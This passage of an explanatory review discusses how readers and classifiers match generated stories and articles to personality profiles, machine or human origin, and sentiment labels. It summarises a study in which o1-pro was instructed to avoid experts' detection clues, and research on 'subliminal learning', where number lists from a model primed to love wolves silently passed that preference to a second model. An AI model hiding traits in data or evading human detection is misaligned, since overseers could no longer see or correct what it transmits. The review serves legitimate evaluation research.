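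As an unconditioned control, the researchers also had three models tell life stories without any personality profile, which shows what kind of narrator the models produce by default. Sonnet scored these narrators between 4.4 and 4.8 out of 5 for honesty-humility, while the average for the human participants was 3.43. They were also more outgoing and more open than the average participant. Repeated stories from the same model varied by less than 0.2 points per trait, compared with 0.55 to 0.75 across the stories written from profiles. Nearly all the variety therefore came from the profiles.

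### Matching a story to a masked profile

A high correlation might partly reflect biographical clues. If a description mentions that someone is a nurse, the story may too, and the scorer may associate certain traits with nurses. Wigler and colleagues therefore ran a label-matching test using masked descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash deleted all biographical facts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked that none remained. A matcher then read a story and tried to pick its masked description from a list of five. The other four belonged to randomly chosen participants, so chance accuracy was 20%. Each of the 290 participants had three lists, for a total of 870 trials.

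| Matcher | Match rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4% | 0.74 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.0% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.2% | 0.94 |

The three trials for each participant share a story, so they aren't independent. Even if the three counted as one trial, the 95% interval around 79% would extend less than five points each way, so the result is far above chance.

Wigler and colleagues think Gemini scored better because it had masked the profiles itself, and they treat the other two scores as the main result, which is safer. Gemini may have left in details that it didn't consider biographical but could still use as clues. However, it had masked all five profiles on each list, so its general editing style couldn't single out the right one. Gemini may also be better at the task. Having another model mask the profiles would settle whether doing the masking raised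 Gemini's score.

Grok's score is the cleanest of the three, because Grok took no part in the masking or the checking.

The wrong profiles were random, as in Persona-Chat. With 15 scores per person, two random people will usually differ a lot on at least one score. Using similar wrong profiles, like the biographies in the film-dialogue study, would probably have lowered the match rate.

The language models that Li and colleagues tested as judges also had trouble with near misses, such as a reply written for a different trait. GPT-5.4 ranked the right pairing above two near misses in only 44.6% of cases, while the researchers' own method, using the open model Qwen2.5, did so in 68.2%.

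Much of that gap comes from ties, which seem to count as failures in these figures. When ties count as half, the two are almost level. Forcing a matcher to choose would hide the cases that GPT-5.4 rated as ties.

Wigler and colleagues only scored the unconditioned stories, but including them in the matching test would have been useful. Such stories should match about 20% of the time overall, because the lists were random. But the matchers would probably keep picking the most honest and outgoing person on each list, so participants who resemble the models' default narrator would match often, even with stories unrelated to them. A breakdown of the 79% by participant would show whether this matters.

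Wigler and colleagues checked for copying by comparing every sentence in the stories, about 2.3 million words in total, with the 60 questionnaire items. No sentence shared more than 70% of its words with an item. This rules out the simplest kind of copying, in which the narrator repeats the questionnaire word for word and the scorer recognises it.

It has little bearing on the matching test, because the matchers never saw the questionnaire. They saw masked versions of the description that GPT-4.1 was given to write the story. If the description calls someone "slow to forgive" and the narrator uses the same phrase, a matcher can pair the two by that phrase alone. Llama often reused rare words from its prompt in the film dialogues, so it would have been worth comparing the stories with their descriptions in the same way.

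All three matchers were language models, so the result shows that the stories contain enough information to identify a profile, but not how much of it a human reader would notice. In *PersonaLLM*, GPT-4 judged extraversion correctly in 31 of 32 stories, while individual human readers were right 68% of the time. GPT-4 had also written those stories, so it may have been unusually good at reading them. A person doing the 2026 task would have to read 8,000 words and then compare five personality profiles.

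### Exaggeration makes a persona easier to recognise

Someone who asks for a slightly impatient character may get one who shouts at waiters. Readers will recognise the impatience more easily, but the character is further from the one requested.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call a simulated persona a caricature if its text is distinguishable from a default person's ("individuation") and overstates the persona's typical features at the expense of the topic ("exaggeration"). In their example, GPT-4 wrote online comments about computers and electronics. Its comments as "a person" were about electronics, while those as "a nonbinary person" were mostly about identity.

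To measure individuation, they trained a classifier to tell the two sets of texts apart. For exaggeration, they identified the words that distinguish text about the persona from text about the topic, and used them to define a direction from topic to persona. They then computed

exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

Here, s is the average similarity of the persona's comments to that direction, t is the same figure for a default person writing about the topic, and p is the figure for the persona writing with no topic. A score of 0 means that the persona's comments are as similar to the direction as a default person's comments on the topic, and a score of 1 means that the topic made no difference to the persona's similarity.

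In simulated interviews, the classifier recognised every persona more than 95% of the time, so individuation couldn't show which ones were caricatures. Exaggeration did vary, and in the online comments it was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and higher for general topics such as health than for specific ones. A match rate resembles the individuation score, and on its own it can't show which texts are caricatures either.

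Cheng and colleagues studied demographic groups, and no human readers took part. That exaggeration makes a subject easier to identify is part of their definition of caricature, so they didn't test it. A simple calculation shows why it should be true of personality scores. Suppose people's real scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 0.6, and a reader's errors have the same standard deviation. If the stories multiply everyone's distance from the average by b, the correlation between real and recovered scores is

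r = b / √(b² + 1)

When the stories are faithful, b is 1 and the correlation is 0.71. If every story doubles the person's distance from the average, the correlation rises to 0.89. The portraits are less accurate, but the correlation is higher because the reader's errors are smaller relative to the differences between characters. Match rates should rise for the same reason.

The personality studies show signs of this. An earlier version of *PersonaLLM* describes its personas as "relatively extreme" compared with people, which is unsurprising, since the prompts only had settings for high and low. The conscientious personas also used more words about achievement than the unconscientious ones, a difference the researchers didn't find in essays by real people.

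Wigler and colleagues used graded scores, which should limit exaggeration. Even so, their correlation of 0.75 is well above the 0.37 to 0.53 that they cite from studies in which programs inferred personality from text by real people. They note that the comparison is unequal because their stories were written to express a personality, while people usually write for other reasons. Exaggeration could also explain part of the difference, which one could test by comparing the spread of the recovered scores with that of the participants' own scores.

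Models can also distort a persona in the opposite direction. The first-stage descriptions already made participants seem about half a point more honest and humble, on a five-point scale, than their own answers did. Wigler and colleagues had picked Opus partly because it was the only model they tried that consistently described undesirable traits without softening them. If every character becomes nicer by the same amount, the correlation doesn't change and the match rate may not change much, even though someone who had asked for a villain would notice the difference.

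### Describing a trait and acting on it

A model can also describe a personality convincingly without acting on it. According to Wigler and colleagues, *The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) found that giving a model a persona changed its answers to personality questionnaires more than it changed its behaviour in tasks.

*PersonaLLM* has a similar gap between questionnaires and stories. On the personality questionnaire, GPT-4's high and low personas differed by more than four standard deviations on every trait. Yet individual readers of the stories scored below 50% on three of the five traits.

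Wigler and colleagues reply that Han and colleagues' prompts gave too little detail, describing each persona in a single sentence. They add that the tasks were economic, and that personality only weakly predicts even people's behaviour in such tasks, with typical correlations of 0.10 to 0.20. Both objections are reasonable, but Wigler and colleagues' own experiment doesn't test them. A life story interview is a long self-description, and a model could tell 8,000 words of stories about its generosity and still keep all the money in an economic game. Answering Han and colleagues would require running the same tasks with the longer persona descriptions.

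The paper compares the stories with the behaviour of the human participants. Language models rated ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, in the stories and in real three-minute conversations by 248 of the participants. The correlations between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.184, ranging from 0.084 for humour to 0.268 for vulnerability. The paper describes nine of the ten correlations as significant at a threshold of 0.005, which corrects for the number of tests, but only five of its p-values are that low.

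Narrators with high emotionality alternated more between positive and negative episodes, with a correlation of 0.303. This finding is harder to attribute to a model repeating adjectives from its prompt. The real people with high emotionality also varied more from one conversation to the next, though that correlation was only 0.170.

A text can also show the requested persona clearly but fail to meet other parts of the request. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models the same tasks with and without a professional role. The role added expert depth to the answers of seven models, but it made all eight worse at following explicit instructions, such as those about length and format, by 17 to 30 percentage points.

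In one example, a model had to write a hospital guideline on heart failure without commas. It passed the instruction-following check when it had no role but failed when it had to answer as a cardiologist. A rater asked to guess the profession would probably have preferred the cardiologist's version.

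## Novice and expert raters telling machine text from human text

A match rate depends on who reads the text. GPT-4, for example, recognised extraversion in the personality stories much more reliably than individual human readers did. Asking people whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a good way to study such differences, because the text's origin is a fact, whereas readers can reasonably disagree about whether a narrator is agreeable. The task is label matching with two labels, "human" and "machine", and the chance baseline is 50% if half the texts are of each kind.

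### Untrained readers and brief training

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether people could tell human text from text by GPT-2 and GPT-3, both now many generations old. They collected 50 human texts in each of three domains (stories, local news and recipes) and had each model write 50 more per domain. On the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, 780 people each rated five passages on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The researchers counted each rating as either "human" or "machine".

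People who read GPT-2's texts alongside human ones identified a text's source correctly 57.9% of the time, and those who read GPT-3's did so 49.9% of the time. The GPT-3 figure comes from 1,950 judgments, so its 95% interval is about 48% to 52% if the judgments are independent. The raters also agreed little on which texts looked artificial, scoring at most 0.05 in every domain on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Even so, about half of their answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

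The researchers analysed 150 of the reasons that raters in the GPT-3 group gave. Nearly half of the points concerned form, such as spelling and style, a quarter concerned content, and the rest concerned what machines can or can't do. Some raters took grammatical errors as a sign of a human writer, while another took them as a sign of a machine, explaining that "Usually AI has terrible grammer". GPT-3's grammar was generally good, which may be why raters answered "human" about two thirds of the time.

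Clark and colleagues then gave another 1,170 people one of three kinds of brief training before they judged GPT-3's texts:

| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Advice on which features help and which mislead | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| Three practice texts, with answers explained | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| The same practice texts, each paired with its opposite | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

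Only the practice texts significantly improved overall accuracy, and the gain wasn't significant in any single domain. The gain on stories is about three standard errors if the judgments are independent, so it may have missed significance because of a correction for multiple comparisons. But a rater who is right 57% of the time is not much use. Practice changed what raters paid attention to more than it changed their accuracy. The share of their reasons that were about content doubled to 50%.

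### People who work with language models

Experience with language models seems to help raters considerably. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first had five freelancers each judge 60 non-fiction articles. The four who didn't use language models for writing labelled 57% of the machine-written articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human-written ones. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, got almost everything right.

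To find more people like the fifth, the researchers recruited ten editors and writers who often used language models and gave them five articles that most of the first group had misjudged. Five of them got at least four right, and four of those five then judged at least 90% of the 60 articles correctly. These four and the original freelancer became the study's experts.

The paper's full title calls people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing "accurate and robust detectors", which is too general, because six of the ten recruits had the right experience and still failed the screening. Counting the original freelancer, 5 of 11 experienced people qualified, compared with none of the four others, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven. The study is much better evidence that some people are very good at detecting machine text than that experience makes them good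 at it.

The experts judged four more batches of 60 articles, for a total of 300. Half of each batch came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The table shows how many of the machine-written articles each expert identified:

| Articles written by | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Majority |
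|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 97% | 87% | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87% | 93% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 90% | 17% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| o1-pro, told how to avoid detection | 90% | 87% | 0% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Human articles wrongly flagged, all batches | 7% | 12% | 2% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

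Individual experts judged between 79% and 96% of the 300 articles correctly, while their majority vote was wrong on only one. The first batch inflates their scores because it was also the screening test, but they still averaged about 90% on the other 240 articles.

Voting helps good raters much more than poor ones. If five people make independent errors and each is right 90% of the time, their majority is right 99% of the time, but if each is right 52% of the time, like the four novices, the majority is right only 54% of the time. A majority score from experts is therefore weak evidence of what one expert would notice, let alone one ordinary reader.

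The experts often made different errors because they relied on different clues. Expert 1 noticed the names of the people quoted, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles included an Emily or a Sarah. Expert 5 considered whether the quotations sounded natural. Expert 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, which worked until o1-pro began using them.

Over half of the experts' explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament". About a third mentioned sentence structure, including listing things in threes, and grammar and originality each came up in roughly a quarter. The novices also considered vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy word. They expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite was true.

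Some of the experts' knowledge applied only to particular models. Expert 2 relied heavily on typical AI words and had never used Claude. In the Claude batch, this expert missed a fifth of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written ones.

Paraphrasing didn't help the machine-written articles pass as human. GPT-4o rewrote its own articles one sentence at a time, using names from the matching human articles because the experts had spotted invented names. The experts still identified 95% of the paraphrased articles on average. They mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations, up from 70% for the articles GPT-4o hadn't paraphrased, likely because the same model did the rewriting and could add more of the words it tends to use to each sentence.

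For the last batch, the researchers compiled the clues the experts had listed into a guide and told o1-pro to avoid them. Average detection fell to 74%, mostly because Expert 3 missed every article.

### Evidence from 2026

Text from newer models can be easier to recognise. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers identified 48.9% of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 37.2% of those altered by Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model.

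The paper's counts suggest that readers sometimes notice the alteration, although the paper concludes that they don't. When "don't know" answers are excluded, readers answered "AI" for half of the altered posts and about a quarter of the human ones. Their overall accuracy was only slightly better than guessing because they favoured "human" and most of the posts were altered.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude without qualification in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot tell machine-written news from human-written news, based on texts by six older models. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so probably only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments were of human texts, which is too few to rule out a moderate ability to tell the two apart. The sample sizes are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants with at least five judgments each would have made more than 5,000.

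Raters who know a subject well can still struggle to identify machine text if they don't know how models write. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In another study it covers, eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had trouble telling AI-generated abstracts in their own field from real ones.

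Language models have also become good at telling machine text from human text. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o their guide to AI writing, it caught 78% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 11% of the human ones. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 human documents. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

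Current text therefore still contains plenty of information about its origin. If a panel of readers scored 50% on it, they would have missed that information, perhaps because readers can't be expected to notice it. Readers may also miss information about other labels, since people did worse than a model judge at matching film dialogue to biographies.

A match rate at chance is weak evidence that generated data contain no trace of the label, because data can carry a trait that no reader could be expected to find. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, researchers tell a language model to love an animal, such as wolves, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a second model on the rest. The second model sometimes picks up the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and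 colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the share of answers mentioning wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. A person asked whether a list of numbers came from a model that loved wolves or one that loved cats would presumably do no better than chance. The effect is fragile. The share was only 12.9% without the system prompt that the second model had seen during training, and the effect disappeared when the researchers retrained all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. Such a trace also would not satisfy someone who asked for a story about wolves.

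### Crowdworkers and teachers judging stories

Raters' skill also matters when they judge quality, which has no right answer to check against. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) took 200 Reddit story prompts, each with a human-written story, and used GPT-2 to generate another story for each prompt. Three crowdworkers rated each story from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Three English teachers rated all 400 stories, the human ones first and GPT-2's a week later, without knowing that a machine had written the second set.

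| Raters | Coherence: human / GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt: human / GPT-2 | Likability: human / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one kind of story each | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 |
| Crowdworkers, both kinds side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| Teachers | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

The first row shows ranges because new workers rated the human stories on each of three days. On some days GPT-2 looked about as good as the human writers. The teachers saw a clear difference on all three qualities, and three more teachers, hired through a freelancing site, confirmed it.

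But the crowdworkers also saw the difference when they read the two stories side by side, and the gaps in their ratings were about two thirds as large as the teachers'. Part of their apparent lack of skill came from having nothing to compare with. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowdworkers rated only one or two. Unlike the crowdworkers, the teachers had also read 200 human stories before they saw any of GPT-2's.

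Some crowdworkers were also careless. On average, 42% of the crowdworkers' ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, while the teachers typically spent 70 to 87 seconds. Having the first group of teachers rate 200 stories cost $187.50, not much more than the $144 it cost with crowdworkers.

### When careful readers disagree

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology students compared 60 pairs of stories. In each pair, one story came from a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, and the other from a model without this feature. The students chose the better story overall and on five aspects of psychological depth, such as empathy and authenticity. A panel of language models scored the same stories on the five aspects.

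| Comparison | Students' overall choices for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the model panel scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 19 of 20 |

Some of the difference comes from how the study counted preferences. The reasoning model won a pair if the panel's average score favored it by any margin, while the students' percentages count single votes. If the study had averaged enough students, a slight preference shared by all of them could have produced a near-unanimous result. The counting method can't explain the DeepSeek result, where the students leaned the other way. The panel's engagement scores were also strongly associated with shorter sentences, so the panel may have been rewarding a style.

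The students are not an obvious standard either, because pairs of them agreed on only 53.8% of choices, when chance would give 50%. Individual students chose the reasoning model's story between 37% and 80% of the time. The paper found some consistency in which aspects mattered to each student, so the disagreement was probably not just carelessness. When readers disagree this much, the average can hide that a story suits one of them very well, which matters if that reader requested it.

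Sometimes the disagreement is between groups. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had language models and trained writers imitate 50 well-known authors in short excerpts. In blind comparisons, 28 readers with training from creative-writing programmes and 516 other college-educated readers chose which of two excerpts was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The table shows how often they chose the AI's excerpt, with the figures for prompted models calculated from the paper's odds ratios:

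| Question and type of model | Trained readers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style: prompted | 29% | 51% |
| Better written: prompted | 27% | 57% |
| Closer to the author's style: fine-tuned on the author's books | 74% | 80% |
| Better written: fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The trained readers could tell that the prompted models had not matched the author's style, and they mostly agreed with one another. The other readers were split almost evenly on style and preferred the AI's writing.

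The detection study found a similar gap between experts and novices. On the same 60 articles by GPT-4o and human journalists, the experts caught 93% of the machine-written ones, while the novices flagged human and machine articles as machine-written at nearly the same rate. If a generator's label is "in the style of Margaret Atwood", a high match rate from a panel of novelists would show that trained readers can recognize the style. A publisher who wants ordinary readers to notice it would have to test the text on ordinary readers.

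## Checking sentiment labels with people and with classifiers

Trained readers are expensive, so researchers usually use a classifier to score thousands of texts. Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026), in *Do NOT Classify and Count*, tested how much using classifiers instead of people changes the result. Three language models wrote very short stories, two trained people labelled a sample of them, and several classifiers labelled every story.

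### What people and classifiers counted

The researchers drew 10,000 pairs of a title and a sentiment (3,500 positive, 3,500 negative and 3,000 neutral). Each model wrote a story of fewer than five sentences for every pair. For 100 of the pairs, two PhD-level researchers in computational linguistics labelled each of the three models' stories as positive, neutral or negative. They agreed on 257 of the 300 stories and settled the other 43 by discussion.

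A story counts as a success if this consensus label equals the requested one. The success rate is

p = Pr[M_h(o) = c]

where o is the story, c is the requested sentiment and M_h(o) is the label people give the story. This is a match rate, with the consensus in place of individual picks. The researchers seem to have paired titles and sentiments at random, so a title that suggests a happy story can't raise the overall rate, and the chance baseline is about one third even without an unconditioned control.

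The table shows how many stories matched according to people, a small off-the-shelf sentiment model (DSS), and two language models prompted to classify them.

| Story model | People (of 100) | DSS (of 10,000) | Llama 3.2 3B (of 10,000) | GPT-5 (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 6,094 | 7,196 | 7,973 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80 | 6,351 | 7,167 | 7,430 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 5,992 | 7,052 | 7,455 |

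The classifiers gave the same Llama 3.3 stories success rates of 61%, 72% and 80%, all below the 87% that people found in their sample. They also ranked the models differently. DSS put Llama 2 first, while GPT-5 put Mistral slightly ahead of it.

The human counts are less biased but much less precise. With the usual standard error, the 95% intervals are 80–94% for Llama 3.3, 72–88% for Llama 2 and 68–84% for Mistral. The gap between Llama 3.3 and Mistral is 2.0 standard errors, which is barely significant. Llama 2 is 1.3 standard errors below Llama 3.3 and 0.7 above Mistral.

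Even the largest gap between models may not be significant. Saaro and colleagues break down each classifier's verdicts by whether people counted the story as a success, and those figures cover only 98 stories for Llama 2 and 96 for Mistral. They don't explain the missing stories, but their published probabilities that one model is better than another fit the smaller totals. With those totals, the match rates would be 87%, 82% and 79%, and the gap between first and last would be 1.5 standard errors, so on these counts alone none of the three models is clearly better than another.

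A paired comparison might still find a difference, because all three models wrote for the same 100 requests. If they mostly failed on the same requests, a smaller gap would be significant. Such overlap is plausible, since the researchers noticed that the models had more trouble with neutral stories. In the extreme case, if every failure was a neutral story and 30% of the sample was neutral, Llama 3.3 would have succeeded on 57% of neutral requests and Mistral on about 30%, which is no better than chance. Someone who wanted neutral stories would need human match rates for each sentiment, which Saaro and colleagues don't report.

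### Why counting verdicts gives a biased rate

Running a classifier on every text and reporting the share it accepts is called "classify and count". The result depends on two error rates. The true positive rate (tpr) is the share of successful stories that the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate (fpr) is the share of failed stories that it accepts. Since a share p of the stories succeed and 1 − p fail,

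reported rate = tpr × p + fpr × (1 − p)

In the paper's example, the classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the generator succeeds 30% of the time. The classifier accepts 27% of the stories correctly and 7% by mistake, so the reported success rate is 34%. For a generator that succeeds 80% of the time, the reported rate would be 74%. The reported rate is too high for the weaker generator and too low for the stronger one, which reduces the difference between them from 50 percentage points to 40.

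Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same formula to language models that grade answers. A judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones overrates systems whose true score is below 75% and underrates those above it. Grading more answers doesn't correct this error. With 10,000 stories, the standard error is only about half a point, so the confidence interval is narrow but centered on the wrong value.

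In the sentiment study, almost all the errors were rejections of stories that people counted as successes. GPT-5 rejected 12 of the 87 Llama 3.3 stories that people counted as successes and accepted none of the 13 that they counted as failures. Lorandi and Belz average three sentiment classifiers to avoid depending on one, but averaging can't remove an error that all three share. Here, averaging would give 71%, 70% and 68%, in the same order as the human counts but 11 to 16 points lower.

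A biased classifier can still rank generators correctly. If tpr and fpr are the same for every generator, and tpr is larger than fpr, the reported rate always rises with the true rate p. In *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) therefore recommend checking a classifier's rankings rather than its accuracy. They trained classifiers to detect five attributes of replies to hate speech and compared the classifiers' rankings of six language models with rankings based on two experts' labels.

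The classifier for replies that point out hypocrisy had a macro-F1 score of only 0.64 (1 is perfect), but its ranking of the six models had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts' ranking. The classifier for empathy scored 0.81, yet its ranking did not correlate significantly with theirs. Six models is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to infer a classifier's agreement with experts on rankings from its F1 score, or the reverse.

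DSS may also have been right to rank Llama 2 above Llama 3.3. With the smaller totals, Llama 3.3's lead in the human counts is only about one standard error.

### Correcting the rate with 100 human labels

Saaro and colleagues correct the classifiers with a method called Bayesian Classify and Count. von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Quantification with Minimal In-Domain Annotations*, introduced it for estimating how common hateful and offensive language is in a collection of texts. For GPT-5's verdicts on Llama 3.3, it works as follows:

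1. The human labels give a first estimate of p. With 87 successes and 13 failures, this is the distribution Beta(88, 14), a curve over the possible values of p that is centred on about 86%.
2. Comparing GPT-5 with people on the same 100 stories gives distributions for its error rates. It accepted 75 of the successes and rejected 12, so tpr follows Beta(76, 13). It accepted none of the 13 failures, so fpr follows Beta(1, 14).
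3. The 9,900 stories without human labels narrow these estimates. A combination of p, tpr and fpr gains weight if tpr × p + fpr × (1 − p) is close to the share of these stories that GPT-5 accepted.
4. A sampling program draws many combinations in proportion to their weight. The average p among them is the corrected rate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

A simpler correction, which Lee and colleagues use, solves the earlier formula for p:

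p = (reported rate − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

For GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, this gives 0.797/0.862, or 92%. The Bayesian estimate is lower, at about 89%, because it also uses the human count of 87 successes.

Saaro and colleagues don't print the corrected rates, but they do report where each one falls in the distribution based on human labels alone. Working back from those figures gives these approximate values:

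| Story model | People only | DSS, before and after | Llama 3.2 3B, before and after | GPT-5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 61% → 87% | 72% → 87% | 80% → 89% |
| Llama 2 7B | 82% | 64% → 84% | 72% → 82% | 74% → 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 60% → 81% | 71% → 80% | 75% → 81% |

The classifiers now nearly agree, and all three rank the models in the same order as people did. The correction also removes false certainty. Based on the raw counts, the probability that Llama 3.3 is better than Llama 2 was 0.00 with DSS and 1.00 with GPT-5. After correction, the probabilities were 0.74 and 0.97, compared with 0.85 from the human labels alone.

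This agreement with people is weak evidence that the correction works, because the corrected rates are based on the same labels they are compared with. Lee and colleagues tested their simpler correction more fairly, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They used 10% of the votes to correct GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts and compared the result with the other 90%. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for all six chatbots they studied, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

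After correction for their errors, the classifiers' verdicts add little information. For Llama 3.3, GPT-5's 9,900 verdicts were worth about 104 extra human labels, and DSS's were worth about 28. The gain is small because the error rates come from only 100 labelled stories. In a simulation with 500 human labels, GPT-5's verdicts on 10,000 stories were worth about 480 more. For a study of this size, paying two people to read another hundred stories per model would have been about as useful as using GPT-5.

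### Whether the human labels are right

The correction assumes that human labels are right on average. The paper's sample stories give some reason to doubt this for the neutral label.

One story titled "Money" is labeled "neutral". In it, Emily smiles as she counts her jackpot winnings and feels a weight lift off her shoulders. The annotation guidelines define a positive story as one with clear praise, satisfaction or relief, so this one is plainly positive. The label is presumably the sentiment the model was supposed to convey, in which case the model failed and the raters should have caught it. If the label is instead the raters' consensus, they mislabeled the story.

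Another sample, labelled "positive", describes a woman who stirs sugar into her coffee, finds the taste well balanced and feels ready for the day. Many readers would call that neutral, and it is less cheerful than the jackpot sample.

The guidelines' examples are also debatable. "The battery died quickly" is labeled negative, but a story in which Sarah crashes her car into a lamppost and is "shaken but unharmed" is labeled neutral. Someone who had asked for a negative story would probably accept the car crash, but a rater who followed the example would count it as a failure. The neutral label also covers ambiguous stories, so a story that mixes good and bad news can get the same label as one with no emotion.

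The correction doesn't account for any of this, because it counts every disagreement between the classifier and the consensus as the classifier's error. Across the three models, GPT-5's labels matched the consensus in 260 of 294 cases (88%) on whether a story succeeded. The two linguists initially gave the same label to 86% of stories. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the linguists could disagree in more ways, but some of GPT-5's apparent errors were probably on borderline stories.

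The bias formula applies to people too. Suppose the raters, by consensus, accept 95% of the stories that a requester would accept and 5% of those the requester would reject. If they accepted 87% of the stories overall, the true rate would be 91%. Correcting a classifier to agree with the raters would reproduce their bias across all 10,000 stories.

### Choosing a label and confirming one

The raters saw each story with its title and chose one of three sentiment labels. But the guidelines also told them to decide "whether the target sentiment is reflected in the story", which requires knowing the target. Saaro and colleagues never state that the raters were blind to it, though their description of the screen suggests they were. Even so, the raters could sometimes have guessed the target from earlier stories, because they read three for each title, all written to the same sentiment.

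In a second experiment, image models had to draw a given number of animals. The raters saw the prompt and answered whether the number matched, so they confirmed a label instead of choosing one.

A rater who accepts every label scores 100% when asked to confirm labels, but a rater who guesses among three sentiments scores only about 33%. Confirmation therefore has no useful chance baseline unless the researcher also shows some texts with the wrong label and counts how often raters accept those.

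People tend to accept the labels they are shown. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 with themes from a list. The workers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when they saw no suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score against the workers' labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels hadn't changed. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

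Those workers had 20 themes to consider, and many excerpts were open to interpretation. Two linguists judging three sentiments would probably be less suggestible. But the tendency also appears in tasks with a definite right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to enter the correct value for any figure they rejected.

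Asking raters to confirm a label probably did little harm in the image experiment, since they could count the animals. It would matter more for the jackpot story. A rater who has to choose a label will probably pick "positive", while one who is told the story should be neutral may decide it is neutral enough.

Confirming is closer to what a requester does, however, because requesters know what they asked for. Researchers could collect both judgments by having raters choose a label first, then revealing the requested sentiment and asking whether the story satisfies it. Raters might choose a different label for the car crash story but then agree that it satisfies the request.

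## Stories written for a particular reader

Nobody requested the stories in the sentiment study, so no reader could say whether a story was what they had hoped for. In some other studies, people judge texts that were generated for them in particular. These studies can help show whether a text that strangers match to its label also pleases its intended reader.

### Stories about the reader

For *MIRRORSTORIES*, Yunusov, Sidat and Emami (2024) had three language models write 1,500 short stories, each about a character with a specified name, age, gender, ethnicity and interest. Each story also illustrated a moral, such as "Kindness is never wasted". Twenty-six students then took part in two tests.

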